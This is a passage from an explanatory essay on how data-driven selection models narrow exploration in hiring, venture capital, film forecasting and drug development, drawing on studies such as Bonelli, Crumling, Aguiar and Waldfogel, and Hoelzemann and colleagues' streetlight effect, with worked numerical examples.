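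The recruiters' deference was reasonable in the short run, because their own ratings did not improve predictions of who would pass once Cowgill took the algorithm's score into account. But disagreement fell from 40% to 15%, and the algorithm had learned from this sort of disagreement. The recruiters saw only candidates the algorithm had approved, so the test did not measure whether anyone would overrule a rejection, which matters more for exploration.

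People also seem to follow a model when it is wrong. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI systems that preferred certain races. An article by Norton (2026) is headlined *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. A person who makes the final decision but nearly always accepts the recommendation adds very little variety to the data.

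The first selection model a company adopts may therefore have better training data than any that follow. It is trained on years of decisions by recruiters with different tastes and moods, while the next model learns mostly from what the first one selected. In Li and colleagues' later period, recruiters gave about 214 of their 2,275 interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants. The conventional model would have given them about 96, so the company would have collected less than half as much evidence about them.

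The company would also find it harder to notice the problem, because reweighting and comparisons between recruiters both stop working once recruiters strictly follow a model.

Cowgill does not recommend keeping recruiters' decisions erratic. The accidental experiments that result are inefficient and poorly targeted, and a bandit algorithm can learn the same things with fewer wasted interviews. But a company has to add exploration to its model deliberately, and it may see no need to if its first model performed well without it.

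### Language models as recruiters

Employers can now screen résumés with a general-purpose language model without training it on their own past hires. The model's selections then depend on its general training, so it may not repeat the company's hiring patterns, but it may introduce others.

The evidence on group bias is mixed. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a large randomised experiment in which leading models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men when qualifications were identical. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found little or no average bias between groups when models had a clear job description to match against, but warned that this does not prove they are neutral. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that models did not reliably decline to choose between equally qualified candidates. The models selected demographic groups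 at different rates and sometimes favoured historically marginalised candidates.

Changing the name on an otherwise identical résumé is a good test for discrimination, but it can't show how a model treats someone with an unusual career. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) provides slightly more relevant evidence. It compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Post-training made models better at choosing applicants for their skills and experience, but 3.6% less likely to hire older workers. That could hurt people who change careers late, even if the model gets better at assessing applicants in general.

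A language model can also develop new preferences while making hiring decisions. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a hiring game set in a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, a model saw a job opening, chose among four applicants from different villages, and then learned whether the hire had succeeded. The villages were invented and their people were equally good at every job, so the model had no reason to prefer one village to another.

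The models nevertheless sorted the villages into different kinds of work, more so than human players did. If the first lawyer from one village succeeded, a model tended to choose its next lawyer from there too, and so learned little about the other villages. Newer and larger models did this more. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models may attend more closely to past results, which leads them to settle on a choice too early. The study's models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, are no longer the latest, but the trend gives little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

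The models lost no points by sorting in this game, because every village was equally good. In a real company, the same sorting could leave a better group of applicants untried.

Asking the models to be fair helped only somewhat, but rewarding them for variety worked much better. Each hire earned a bonus of 1/(1 + n) points, where n was the number of people from that village already hired for that type of job. The first hire earned one extra point, as much as a successful hire did, and the second earned half a point. With this bonus, almost all the models spread jobs more evenly than random choice would have.

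Like an exploration bonus, this shrinks with experience, but it rewards variety even when the model has nothing left to learn. Wu and colleagues note that enforcing variety can reduce the total number of good hires if success rates actually differ between groups, for example because of education.

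## Venture capital and film: predicting ordinary success and missing rare hits

In venture capital and film, a few companies or films bring in most of the money. A selection model can therefore raise the share of choices that succeed while lowering the total return. This problem hardly arises in hiring, where an employer filling analyst posts can treat one good hire as worth about as much as another.

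### More successes and less money

Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 20 start-ups. Some candidates are *familiar*, with businesses much like those that investors have backed before, and others are *unusual*. In this made-up market, the odds are:

| | Fails and returns nothing | Modest success, returns $2 million | Hit, returns $50 million | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50% | 49% | 1% | $1.48 million |
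| Unusual | 75% | 20% | 5% | $2.90 million |

Familiar companies succeed twice as often, but unusual ones return nearly twice as much on average because they are five times as likely to be hits. A model trained to predict success will correctly score familiar companies higher, and a fund that follows it will invest only in those. Suppose the model is also good at telling familiar companies apart, which raises the share of modest successes among its picks from 49% to 64%. It still can't raise the share of hits above 1%.

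| Portfolio | Expected successes | Expected hits | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random picks, 10 familiar and 10 unusual | 7.5 | 0.6 | $43.8 million |
| Random picks, 20 familiar | 10 | 0.2 | $29.6 million |
| The model's picks, 20 familiar | 13 | 0.2 | $35.6 million |

The model's better picks are worth $6 million, but giving up the unusual companies costs the fund about $14 million.

The fund could easily miss this. The mixed portfolio has no hits 54% of the time, and then it returns an average of $14 million on the $20 million invested. The model's portfolio returns about $26 million when it has no hits. Anyone comparing one typical fund of each kind would probably conclude that the model was a success.

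Training the model to predict returns instead of successes would fix the problem if the fund had enough data. Suppose it has records of 50 unusual companies. It can roughly estimate their ordinary success rate, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. But it should expect only two or three hits among the 50, and it has a 28% chance of seeing one or none. With one hit and the usual number of modest successes, the average return on the unusual companies in its records would be $1.4 million, just below the figure for familiar ones. A fund that always chose the highest predicted return would then stop backing unusual companies and might never discover its mistake.

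### Which successes the models predict

Hits are also slow to appear, which gives model builders a reason to predict something else. *The Gaining Paths to Investment Success* (2025) presents a model that predicts whether a start-up will raise more money within a year of its first funding round. That outcome is common and analysts can observe it quickly, but a start-up can raise a second round without ever becoming a hit.

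*VCBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models on venture capital decisions, uses a much stricter definition of success. Founders count as successful only if their latest company raised more than $500 million, or was acquired or went public at a valuation above $500 million. Companies that started with $100,000 to $4 million count as unsuccessful if they had no exit, listing or substantial further funding within eight years. A model trained to this standard in 2026 would therefore have no complete record for companies founded after 2018.

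Even this benchmark makes hits look more common than they probably are. Of its 9,000 founders, 810 (9%) succeeded. Roughly 45,000 American start-ups raised more than $100,000 in the period it mainly covers. If the 810 were all the successes among them, the real rate would be under 2%.

Predicting ordinary success is still useful. Chicago Booth's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* describes a study in which the researcher Davenport trained an algorithm on information available when start-ups were in incubator or accelerator programmes. He compared its predictions with investors' decisions and found that venture capitalists had spent millions of dollars on companies they should have known would do badly. But he counted any merger, stock-market listing, or funding round from Series C (the third major round) onwards as a successful exit. The study is good evidence that investors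 could avoid more failures, but weaker evidence that an algorithm could help them find more hits.

### What changed when investors adopted the models

Bonelli (2023), in *Data-driven Investors*, studied how venture capital firms' choices changed after they adopted data technologies such as machine learning. He classed a fund as "data-driven" if it employed data analysts to build data systems and design algorithms for screening start-ups (as described in Foucault, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*). The share of such funds rose between 2000 and 2020. Hiring these analysts shows that a firm could build a selection model, but not how far its partners deferred to it.

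Bonelli also measured how familiar each start-up was by comparing its business description with those of earlier venture-backed companies in the same industry. He called this measure *backward-similarity*. A high score means a company is doing something close to what others have already tried. The measure depends on how companies describe themselves, so a new product described in conventional language may look more familiar than it is.

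The adopters changed in three ways:

- They moved their investments towards start-ups with high backward-similarity.
- Within that familiar group, they became better at choosing companies that survived and raised further funding. They had no such advantage with unusual companies.
- They became less likely to back companies that went on to a stock-market listing or obtained highly cited patents.

The made-up portfolio shows the same pattern. In the HEC Paris interview *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*, Bonelli explained that past data are informative about companies like earlier ones but not about breakthroughs. Foucault and colleagues give a stock market example that also applies here. Past sales data can help forecast short-term demand for existing products, but they help little in judging hydrogen-powered aircraft, because nobody has used the technology at scale.

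Firms that adopt AI might have been turning cautious anyway. To isolate the effect of adoption, Bonelli used the 2006 launch of Amazon's cloud computing service, Amazon Web Services. Renting computing power made it much cheaper to start a software or web business, so the number of start-ups rose sharply in some industries. Investors in those industries had far more companies to screen, which gave them a stronger reason to automate. The timing of the launch did not depend on investors' tastes, and the results again suggested that adoption made firms more cautious.

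The argument assumes that the cloud launch affected investors' choices mainly by pushing them towards automated screening, which is open to some doubt. Cheaper computing also changed how much money a start-up needed and how much an investor could learn from a small first investment, and venture capitalists changed their approach in response. An investor making many small investments in web companies might have had a different mix of successes even without a model. But that alone wouldn't obviously explain why the adopters improved only among familiar businesses, a pattern one would expect from a model trained on past companies.

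Listings and patents are also not the same as financial returns, and enough ordinary successes could make up for a few missing hits. In the hypothetical portfolio, however, about 85% of the model's picks would have to be modest successes, instead of 64%, to match the mixed portfolio's return. Highly cited patents also matter because other companies and the public may benefit from an invention even if the fund that paid for it earns little.

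Most of Bonelli's evidence also predates today's language models, which can read a pitch document and reason about a product that has no close precedent. They may be better at judging unusual companies than the models he studied. But an investor who tests or tunes a language model against past funding rounds will again reward it for predicting the common outcome.

In *Looking at venture capitalists in the rearview mirror*, Mazet Sonilhac asks whether founders might eventually start more ventures that resemble earlier ones if investors fund those. Job applicants have already adapted in a similar way, but Bonelli's results concern investors' choices and don't show whether founders have done so.

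### A wider search and a narrower choice

Research by Melissa Crumling seems at first to contradict Bonelli. In a summary of her newer paper for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, she reports that data-driven venture capital firms made about 20% more investments a year outside their usual networks, meaning in start-ups outside the main American hubs or outside the firm's core industry. The firms did not make more investments overall, so these replaced more conventional ones. The firms became particularly likely to back first-time founders, founders who had not attended elite universities, and companies in regions with little earlier venture investment.

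An earlier draft, *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists* (Crumling, 2024), gives a better sense of scale. It covers 927 American firms from 2010 to 2022 and dates adoption from a firm's first data-related hire. After adoption, firms made 15% more investments a year outside California, Massachusetts and New York, or about half an extra investment each. In places with fewer than 25 venture investments over the previous five years, the increase was 60%, but this meant only one extra investment per firm every six or seven years.

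Growth alone might lead a firm both to hire a data scientist and to invest in new places and industries, so Crumling compared the adopters with firms that had hired a new general partner in the same year. Both groups were expanding, but the adopters were significantly more likely to invest outside the hubs and their core industries. That makes it fairly likely that the data tools contributed.

Both researchers can be right because they measure different kinds of variety. Suppose a Californian software fund used to back 20 companies a year, all in California, and half had unusual products. After hiring data scientists, it backs 12 companies in California and 8 in Ohio and Georgia, but 18 of the 20 sell some variation on booking software. The portfolio is now more varied by location but less varied by type of business.

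The same can happen when a fund leaves its core industry. A software investor that backs its first healthcare company has gone outside its network. But if the company resembles fifty earlier healthcare start-ups, it would count as familiar under Bonelli's measure, which compares start-ups with everything venture capitalists have funded in that industry, not just with this investor's own past choices.

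The two studies also cover different stages of investing. Crumling looks mainly at *sourcing*, or finding companies to consider, while Bonelli looks at *screening*, or deciding which ones to pursue. Traditionally, about 60% of deals came through investors' professional networks, but software that searches company registers, hiring records and web traffic can find founders whom nobody in those networks knows. A firm can therefore search far more widely and still apply a filter that favours familiar businesses.

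For *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (2026), Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues interviewed 30 people at venture capital firms that make substantial use of AI, between May and December 2025. One firm's system processes about 1,000 leads a week and narrows them to a few dozen. Another firm estimated that only the top 5% to 7% of teams get a partner's direct attention. People still make every final investment decision, but most of the data-driven firms use score thresholds to decide which companies a person will look at. As in résumé screening, most of the deference to models can happen before the final decision.

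Some of these firms set their thresholds low to avoid filtering out atypical founders, and accept more weak candidates as a result. Others rely more on measures of past performance, especially for older companies with more data. These firms are unusually advanced users, so their habits may not be typical. But *Artificial Intelligence in Venture Capital* (2025), a survey of European investors, also found that adoption had risen markedly since 2022 and that screening was the most common use.

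### Do the distant investments become hits?

Crumling's findings on performance are harder to reconcile with Bonelli's. In the 2024 draft, data-driven investments outside the hubs were more likely to fail than those inside them, but also more likely to go public or reach a valuation of at least $1 billion. This suggests that searching neglected places can find hits as well as ordinary successes, perhaps because fewer investors compete for the same companies.

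In the newer summary, out-of-network companies had no advantage in raising early follow-on funding, and Crumling reports their higher rate of major success among those that survived the early rounds. A comparison among survivors can be misleading. Suppose 30 out of 100 out-of-network companies survive and 6 become hits, while 50 out of 100 in-network companies survive and 8 become hits. The out-of-network companies then have a higher hit rate among survivors, 20% against 16%, but a lower rate overall, 6% against 8%. The draft's results suggest this may not have happened, but an investor deciding where to invest today needs the overall rate.

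Even if the distant companies do better overall, there may be too few of them to offset a shift towards familiar businesses in the rest of the portfolio. For a firm making 20 investments a year, one extra investment outside the hubs every two years is 2.5% of the total.

Those few investments may be worth more to other investors than to the firm that makes them. After a data-driven firm first entered a region with little venture activity, activity there rose by roughly 10% to 30% on measures including the number of investors and the number of start-ups getting their first venture funding. Crumling suggests that the first investment draws attention to the region. But she found that data-driven firms tend to pick places where entrepreneurship is already growing, so some of the increase might have happened without them.

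### Backing hits without being able to spot them

A possible defence of selection models is that human investors are also bad at finding hits. Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026) offer some support for this in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* Using data on 26,522 start-ups and 8,249 investors, they compared each investor's real portfolio with 1,000 random versions, in which they replaced each company with a random one from the same year, industry and region.

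Each company's *multiple* was the amount it raised in its next funding round divided by the amount it raised in the current one, or zero if it raised nothing within three years. Real portfolios were no more likely than random ones to have very high average multiples. They were slightly less likely to consist entirely of zeros, so investors may have had a little skill at avoiding bad outcomes. Even the best-performing investors did no better than would be expected of the luckiest of thousands of random portfolios.

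This doesn't show that random selection could replace venture capitalists, because the random portfolios contained only companies that some venture capitalist had already chosen to fund, and they kept each investor's choice of industry, region and timing. The multiples are also based on amounts raised instead of company valuations, and cover only the next round, so a company that became enormous ten years later would stand out only if that round was unusually large.

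But if investors can't recognise hits in advance, the number they get depends on how many unusual companies they back. The mixed fund in the made-up example picked at random within each type, yet it could expect three times as many hits as the fund that used the model. A fund that switches to familiar companies loses those hits even if nobody there had a talent for spotting them.

### Forecasting tools in film studios

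A few films also bring in a large share of the box office, but there is much less evidence about how studios use selection models. The clearest case is Warner Bros., which signed up for Cinelytic's revenue forecasts in 2020. 20th Century Fox built its own system, Merlin, to predict which audiences a new film would attract. These forecasts can inform the decision to make a film (the *greenlight*), but they can also help a studio market a film it has already made. So the use of these systems is not evidence that either studio turned films down because of a low score.

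Much of the public information for 2025 and 2026 comes from vendors such as Cinelytic and Quilty. Their claims describe the forecasts they sell but don't establish which studios follow them, or how often a low forecast stops a film.

Whether such a forecast would discourage hits depends partly on a technical choice that a studio executive might never hear about. Suppose one type of film reliably earns $60 million. Another type earns $20 million nine times out of ten and $600 million the tenth time, for an average of $78 million. The forecast for the second type depends on which errors the model learns to minimise:

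| What the model minimises | Forecast for the second type | Type it ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in dollars | $78 million | Second |
| Absolute error in dollars | $20 million | First |
| Squared error in the logarithm of revenue | $28 million | First |

A model trained to minimize squared error predicts average revenue, while one trained to minimize absolute error predicts the median, which ignores how large the hits are. Analysts often use the logarithm of revenue so that a few huge figures don't dominate the results. This is sensible for describing a typical film, but it largely removes the reason for making a film whose appeal is a small chance of a huge hit.

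A forecast of $20 million would also be exactly right for 90% of these films. A model could therefore have an impressive accuracy rate and miss every hit, although that doesn't mean Cinelytic's does. A studio that wants to know should ask how the model did on the few films that earned the most, and whether it gives a range of outcomes as well as a single figure. (If the studio also cuts marketing for films with low forecasts, it may help those forecasts come true.)

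### Why unpredictable quality makes extra titles valuable

When digital technology made recording and distribution much cheaper, music producers tried many more titles, and the number of new music products tripled between 2000 and 2008. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, estimated how much listeners gained from the additional music.

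Record companies don't know in advance which titles people will like. If they release three times as many, some of those they would once have rejected turn out to be very popular. The usual explanation for the gains from offering more titles is the *long tail*, in which an online shop has unlimited shelf space and can stock obscure titles that suit a few customers. This explanation treats the extra titles as the ones with the least appeal, so it doesn't account for the unexpected hits.

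An example with nine songs shows the difference. One is worth 100 to listeners, one is worth 40, one is worth 20, and the other six are worth 5 each. If a label can predict quality perfectly, its first three releases are worth 160, and the other six add 30. If it can't predict quality at all, three random songs are worth about 63 on average, and releasing the other six adds about 127. The six extra releases add more than four times as much value when the label can't predict quality, because they could easily include the best song.

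Real labels fall between these extremes. Aguiar and Waldfogel statistically modeled how well a label might forecast a title's appeal and how listeners choose what to buy. They found that tripling the number of titles benefited listeners substantially more when titles were added in order of *expected* quality than in order of *actual* quality, as in the conventional long-tail calculation. Their working paper put the difference at perhaps more than tenfold. A version quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The long tail is better than you think* (2016) gives an illustrative figure of almost 20 times.

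The exact multiple depends on how well the industry can predict success, and Aguiar and Waldfogel acknowledge in a post for LSE that this is hard to know. If a new model made hits more predictable, a company would lose less by releasing fewer titles. The danger is that a company will cut titles because a model predicts ordinary performance well, even though hits are as unpredictable as before.

Film studios can't simply copy the music industry. A song can cost very little to record, while a single film can use a large part of a studio's annual budget. The estimates also measure benefits to listeners and society, but a studio keeps only part of the value its films create. The argument is therefore strongest for the cheaper stages, such as commissioning scripts or making low-budget films, where a studio can try many ideas before spending heavily on any of them.

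No published study appears to have measured whether forecasting tools make films less original. Researchers could test this with a method like Bonelli's, comparing the plots of films that studios approved before and after adopting a tool with the plots of earlier films. They would also need records of which scripts the studios rejected and what the tool had predicted for them. Without those records, it would be hard to separate the tools' effect from studios' liking for sequels, which long predates machine learning.

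## Drug development: early promising results and the neglect of other targets

Drug development leaves better records than film. Companies patent molecules early and have to report clinical trials publicly, so researchers can see what companies tried, what failed and, to some extent, what nobody tried.

Scientists usually begin by choosing a *target*, such as a protein involved in a disease or the gene that encodes it, and then look for a *compound* that acts on it. There are over 19,000 protein-coding genes and more than 10⁶⁰ possible molecules, so nobody can test them all. Promising compounds are tested in cells and animals, then in three phases of clinical trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, Phase 2 gives the first real evidence of whether the drug works in patients, and Phase 3 tests it in many more patients.

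Data pile up on familiar targets because each study makes the next one easier. A scientist who picks a well-known gene can start from earlier results and a theory of what the gene does. According to L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* (2026), established targets tend to carry less risk early in development, but drugs for them may face more competitors. According to research cited by Hoelzemann and colleagues, 1% of genes still account for 22% of all publications about genes. Approved drugs act on fewer than 10% of genes.

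That concentration might make sense if the popular genes were the most important. Hoelzemann and colleagues examined whether an early, fairly promising result can hold back the search for something better. They call this the *streetlight effect*, after the story of a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

### A good option that stops the search

In one example of the model from the paper, five researchers choose among five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. In each of two rounds, every researcher picks a project and collects its value. Researchers who pick the same project each get the full amount. After the first round, everyone sees what the chosen projects were worth.

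If nobody knows anything at the start, every project has the same expected value, 3.6, so researchers lose nothing by spreading out. They try all five, and there is a 67% chance that at least one is worth 15. In the second round, everyone picks the best project. The group's expected total is about 73.

Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. A researcher who tries an unknown project instead gives up 2.4 on average in the first round. The unknown project has a 20% chance of being worth 15, which would bring the researcher 9 more in the second round, so the expected gain is 1.8, less than the expected loss. All five researchers therefore choose the known project twice, the group collects 60, and nobody finds a project worth 15.

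The trial would have benefited the group, because a discovery helps all five researchers in the second round. The expected gain is 9, and the expected loss is 2.4. But the person who explores takes the whole loss and gets a fifth of the gain, so each researcher leaves exploring to the others. Economists call this *free-riding*. If four researchers had tried the unknown projects while the fifth took the 6, the group could have expected about 77. The information was not harmful in itself, but it meant that individuals had to give up a better expected payoff to explore.

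A fairly good project keeps researchers away from all the others. A project known to be worthless doesn't have this effect, because researchers avoid it and explore the rest. The effect also differs from the hot stove effect, in which people stay away from an option that began badly.

The result depends on how common big successes are. If the chance of a payoff of 15 rose to 30% and the chance of nothing fell to 60%, trying an unknown project would bring an expected loss of 0.9 and an expected gain of 2.7, so researchers would explore for their own benefit. If a payoff of 15 were extremely rare, exploring wouldn't be worthwhile even for the group.

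### Rubies and diamonds

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in a preregistered online experiment. In the main version, 120 participants played 20 rounds each in groups of five, choosing among five mountains. Each mountain hid a topaz (60% chance), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%), worth, for example, 1, 6 and 11 respectively. Each round had two periods, as in the model. Some groups started with no information, while others could see what one mountain contained.

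| What the group could see at the start | Share of unknown mountains explored | Diamond found, if there was one | Earnings as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 73% |
| A topaz | 89% | 100% | 75% |
| A ruby | 45% | 46% | 68% |
| A diamond | 3% | 100% | 99% |

Seeing a ruby lowered a group's earnings by about 5% and its chance of finding a diamond by 56 percentage points, after adjustment for differences between sessions. The information would have seemed helpful at first, because groups that saw a ruby earned about €4.80 more than uninformed groups in the first period. In the second period, they earned about €8 less.

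Some participants looked beyond the ruby, although the model predicts that none would. Those with a greater tolerance for risk did so more often. A few such people can keep a whole group from settling for the ruby, because everyone sees what they find.

The streetlight effect weakened when participants competed for the same gems. When only the first three people to choose a mountain got paid, a ruby still reduced exploration by about 20 points and discoveries by about 24, but it no longer lowered earnings. When only the first person got paid, the effect disappeared because the others had to go elsewhere anyway. These versions had only 30 participants each, and the drop in discoveries under moderate competition was borderline statistically significant.

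### Genes that people share with mice

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in real research on two inherited diseases. Tangier disease is a rare condition that causes extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol. A 1982 study found a moderate link to the gene APOA1, and this result drew attention away from other candidates. Scientists did not identify the real cause, mutations in the gene ABCA1, until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, which affects the colon, early work found only weak links. Scientists searched more widely and found the responsible gene, APC, in 1991, eight years earlier than ABCA1, although similar numbers of papers had been published on the two diseases.

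To see whether this was typical, Hoelzemann and colleagues used DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They counted scores in the top 10% as breakthroughs, those in the next 30% as medium and the rest as low. They compared diseases whose best gene by 2000 had a medium score with diseases whose best gene had a low one, and followed both groups to 2019.

The abstract reports that diseases with an early promising target were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than those where early efforts failed, and the text adds an average delay of 2.8 years. These figures match the results for diseases with more than 25 publications. In the main sample, which sets the minimum at 10, the differences are 10.5 points and 1.7 years. With a minimum of just over five, the difference in breakthroughs shrinks to about 4 points and could easily be due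 to chance.

The evidence that the search narrowed is more consistent. After scientists found a disease's first medium gene, the number of new genes they explored per paper fell by about 24% of its average level, with no sign of a decline before the discovery.

A disease without a breakthrough may have no excellent target to find. When the researchers kept only diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, the estimated delay fell to about nine months and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that medium results narrow research than that they cause a delay of any particular length.

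Scientists' early choices might also reflect something about the disease, such as how hard it is to study. To account for this, the researchers used the fact that many human genes have a close counterpart in mice. Scientists can study these genes cheaply in the laboratory, so they tend to study them first, and the genes appeared in publications about 2.6 years earlier than other comparable genes. By chance, the share of these genes that are medium varies between diseases. Of the candidate genes for Tangier disease with a mouse counterpart, 7 out of 27 were medium, compared with 2 out of 23 for Gardner syndrome. Diseases with a higher share were more likely to have a medium gene as their best early result, and they later had fewer breakthroughs and less exploration.

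This supports a causal effect but gives little information about its size. The mouse comparison gives enormous estimates (60 percentage points and 16 years), partly because its comparison group includes diseases that already had a breakthrough by 2000. The comparison also assumes that the share of medium genes affects later discoveries only through what scientists found early. But if many of a disease's convenient genes are medium, fewer of them may be excellent.

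The DisGeNET score is also a problem because it counts publications and gives extra credit for evidence from mice. A gene that nobody has studied can't get a high score, however important it is. This is a form of selective labels that the study cannot avoid.

The field evidence on competition is also thin. Among diseases with the fewest research leaders, an early medium gene was associated with a drop of about 17 percentage points in the chance of a breakthrough. Among those with the most, the drop was about 4 points, with a margin of error of roughly 30 points either way. These results are consistent with the theory but don't confirm it.

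### From data to models trained on the data

Nobody in this research followed a selection model. The participants and scientists saw earlier results and made up their own minds. For the effect to carry over to a model trained on such results, four things would have to hold:

- The model ranks a well-studied medium target above targets that nobody has studied. A greedy model usually would, because the average unknown target is poor. An exploration bonus could reverse the order.
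- The company defers to the ranking.
- The model can't tell from other information which of the unstudied targets are good.
- Much better targets exist, and they are common enough to be worth looking for.

Free-riding is not on this list, since deference could produce a streetlight effect even in a company with no rivals to free-ride on. In the example with five projects, a company that controlled all five researchers would collect the whole benefit of a discovery, so it would have good reason to try the unknown projects. A greedy model would still recommend the known project to every researcher, because it assigns no value to learning.

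The third condition is the most doubtful, because a model may be able to infer a good deal about an unstudied target from genetics or protein shape. Hoelzemann and colleagues warn that AI trained on uneven data can narrow the search, but they also point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which covers both neglected and well-known proteins.

### Why companies develop fewer novel drugs

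Drug companies were avoiding novelty long before models could have influenced their choices. Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2022), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, measured how much each new drug candidate's chemical structure overlapped with those of earlier candidates. More than 15% of new candidates shared over 80% of their substructures with an earlier one. The cholesterol drugs Mevacor and Zocor, for example, overlap by 82%.

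Among drug candidates for the same disease that entered development in the same quarter, a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty was associated with a 24% lower chance of approval (for example, 7.6% instead of 10%). Yet patents on novel candidates were worth about 10% more, judging by the company's share price response, which already accounts for the risk of failure. A selection model trained to predict approval would correctly rate these candidates lower, but its predictions would not reflect their extra value, for much the same reason that a venture capital model fails to identify rare hits.

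Krieger and colleagues argue that companies avoid novel drugs because a failure could leave them short of money, and raising more from outside investors is expensive. They tested this using Medicare Part D, which extended prescription drug coverage for older Americans and enriched some companies more than others, depending on how long their patents would protect their drugs for older people. Companies that gained more developed more new candidates, and most of the increase came from novel ones. The new drugs were for patients of all ages, including children, so the companies weren't just responding to higher demand from older patients. Among listed companies, those that had held little cash responded strongly, while those that already had plenty didn't respond.

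So a company could replace its selection model with human judgement and still develop too few novel drugs. More cash, or a way of sharing the risk, might help more than replacing the model.

Companies also undervalue what they learn from novel drugs, according to *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger et al., 2023). The paper links each drug candidate to its *successors*, later drugs that resembled it but did not resemble anything earlier. A model trained on approvals would treat the candidate Proellex simply as a failure, because safety concerns kept it off the market. But Proellex had five successors, one of which became the contraceptive Ella, now on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines.

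Across all the drugs in the study, successors of unapproved candidates earned over $16 billion a year, compared with about $10 billion for successors of approved drugs. An approved drug's successors earned more on average, but there were far more unapproved candidates. Some of those candidates were still in development, and a chemical resemblance doesn't prove that the later scientists learned from the earlier drug. Still, novel candidates had about 29% more successors for each standard deviation of novelty, and companies were about 15% less likely to take them into clinical trials. Approved novel drugs earned more than less novel ones, which suggests that companies set a higher bar for them.

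In this study, companies were choosier about novel drugs where they had more competitors, which seems to contradict the streetlight results. In the streetlight experiment, competitors took the rewards of the known option, which gave latecomers a reason to look elsewhere. Competitors in drug development can also use what a company learns from its novel drug, which gives the company less reason to develop it. Both effects could occur in the same disease, and which is stronger probably depends on how crowded the known targets are and how easily competitors can copy.

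### Where AI helped find new candidates

*AI on Drugs* (Lou and Wu, 2021) provides some of the most direct evidence on how AI affected novelty in drug development. Lou and Wu used patents and job advertisements to estimate the AI capability of 644 drug and biotechnology firms from 2010 to 2019. A one-standard-deviation increase in capability was associated with about 3% more new drug candidates entering preclinical research.

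On a scale of chemical novelty from 0 to 1, AI capability was associated with more drug candidates in the middle range, from 0.3 to 0.7. It had no detectable effect on the number of close copies of existing drugs or of the most novel candidates. The effect was stronger for drugs with a known mechanism.

Lou and Wu think AI adds little for the least and most novel drugs. Chemists are already good at making small changes to existing drugs, so AI isn't worth the expense. For radically new drugs, there are too few data to learn from. A known mechanism helps because experts can check whether a suggested compound makes biological sense and rule out false leads before an expensive trial.

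These results only partly support the worry about lost exploration. The extra candidates associated with AI capability were moderately novel, not close copies of existing drugs. The number of highly novel candidates didn't detectably fall, although their share of the total would have shrunk a little. Highly novel candidates were so rare in the data that a modest effect in either direction would have been hard to detect.

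Machine learning can help find new kinds of drugs when the mechanism is familiar, as it did with the antibiotic halicin. Researchers used it to search more than 100 million molecules and found one that killed many drug-resistant bacteria in animal studies and had a structure unlike earlier antibiotics. Lou and Wu contrasted this with artemisinin, the malaria drug that Youyou Tu developed after finding a clue in a single sentence of an ancient book. They argued that AI could not have understood the text well enough to make the connection. Language models have since removed much of that obstacle, but one sentence is still very little for a model to learn from.

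More drug candidates in the laboratory may not lead to more drugs in trials. *How Does AI Change Drug Development?*, a recent working paper by Kwon, Park and Lee, found no significant overall effect of AI capability on the number of clinical trials that companies started.

### What AI-assisted companies are working on

AI-assisted drug development clusters where data are plentiful. A review by Jayatunga and colleagues, summarised in *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine*, covered 75 compounds from AI-focused biotechnology companies, all of which had reached clinical trials. About half the studies were in cancer. *Computer-aided drug discovery* attributes the large number of cancer programmes mainly to the large amount of data on kinases, a family of enzymes that many cancer drugs block, rather than to any special advantage of AI in treating cancer.

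The clustering doesn't show that AI made drug development narrower. Conventional companies may favour cancer just as much, and a new company might start with a familiar target to prove that its technology works. To separate these explanations from an effect of AI, researchers would need to compare the targets of AI-focused companies with those of similar companies that started at the same time without AI.

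The choice of target matters because current systems seem better at designing compounds than at predicting which targets will help patients. In the Jayatunga review, 21 of 24 compounds succeeded in Phase 1, above the usual industry rate, but only 4 of 10 succeeded in Phase 2, which is about normal. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase 1 mostly depends on the properties of the molecule, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. With only ten compounds, the true Phase 2 rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. But if the pattern holds, AI has so far made it easier to produce a decent molecule for a target without making unfamiliar targets much less risky.

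A company could use that advantage to make more drugs for well-known targets, or spend the savings on testing targets that others have ignored. Both seem to be happening. BiopharmaTrend's *A Landscape of AI-discovered Molecules and Target Novelty Analysis* looked at the leading programmes of nine AI drug companies and found targets ranging from highly novel to very old and well known.

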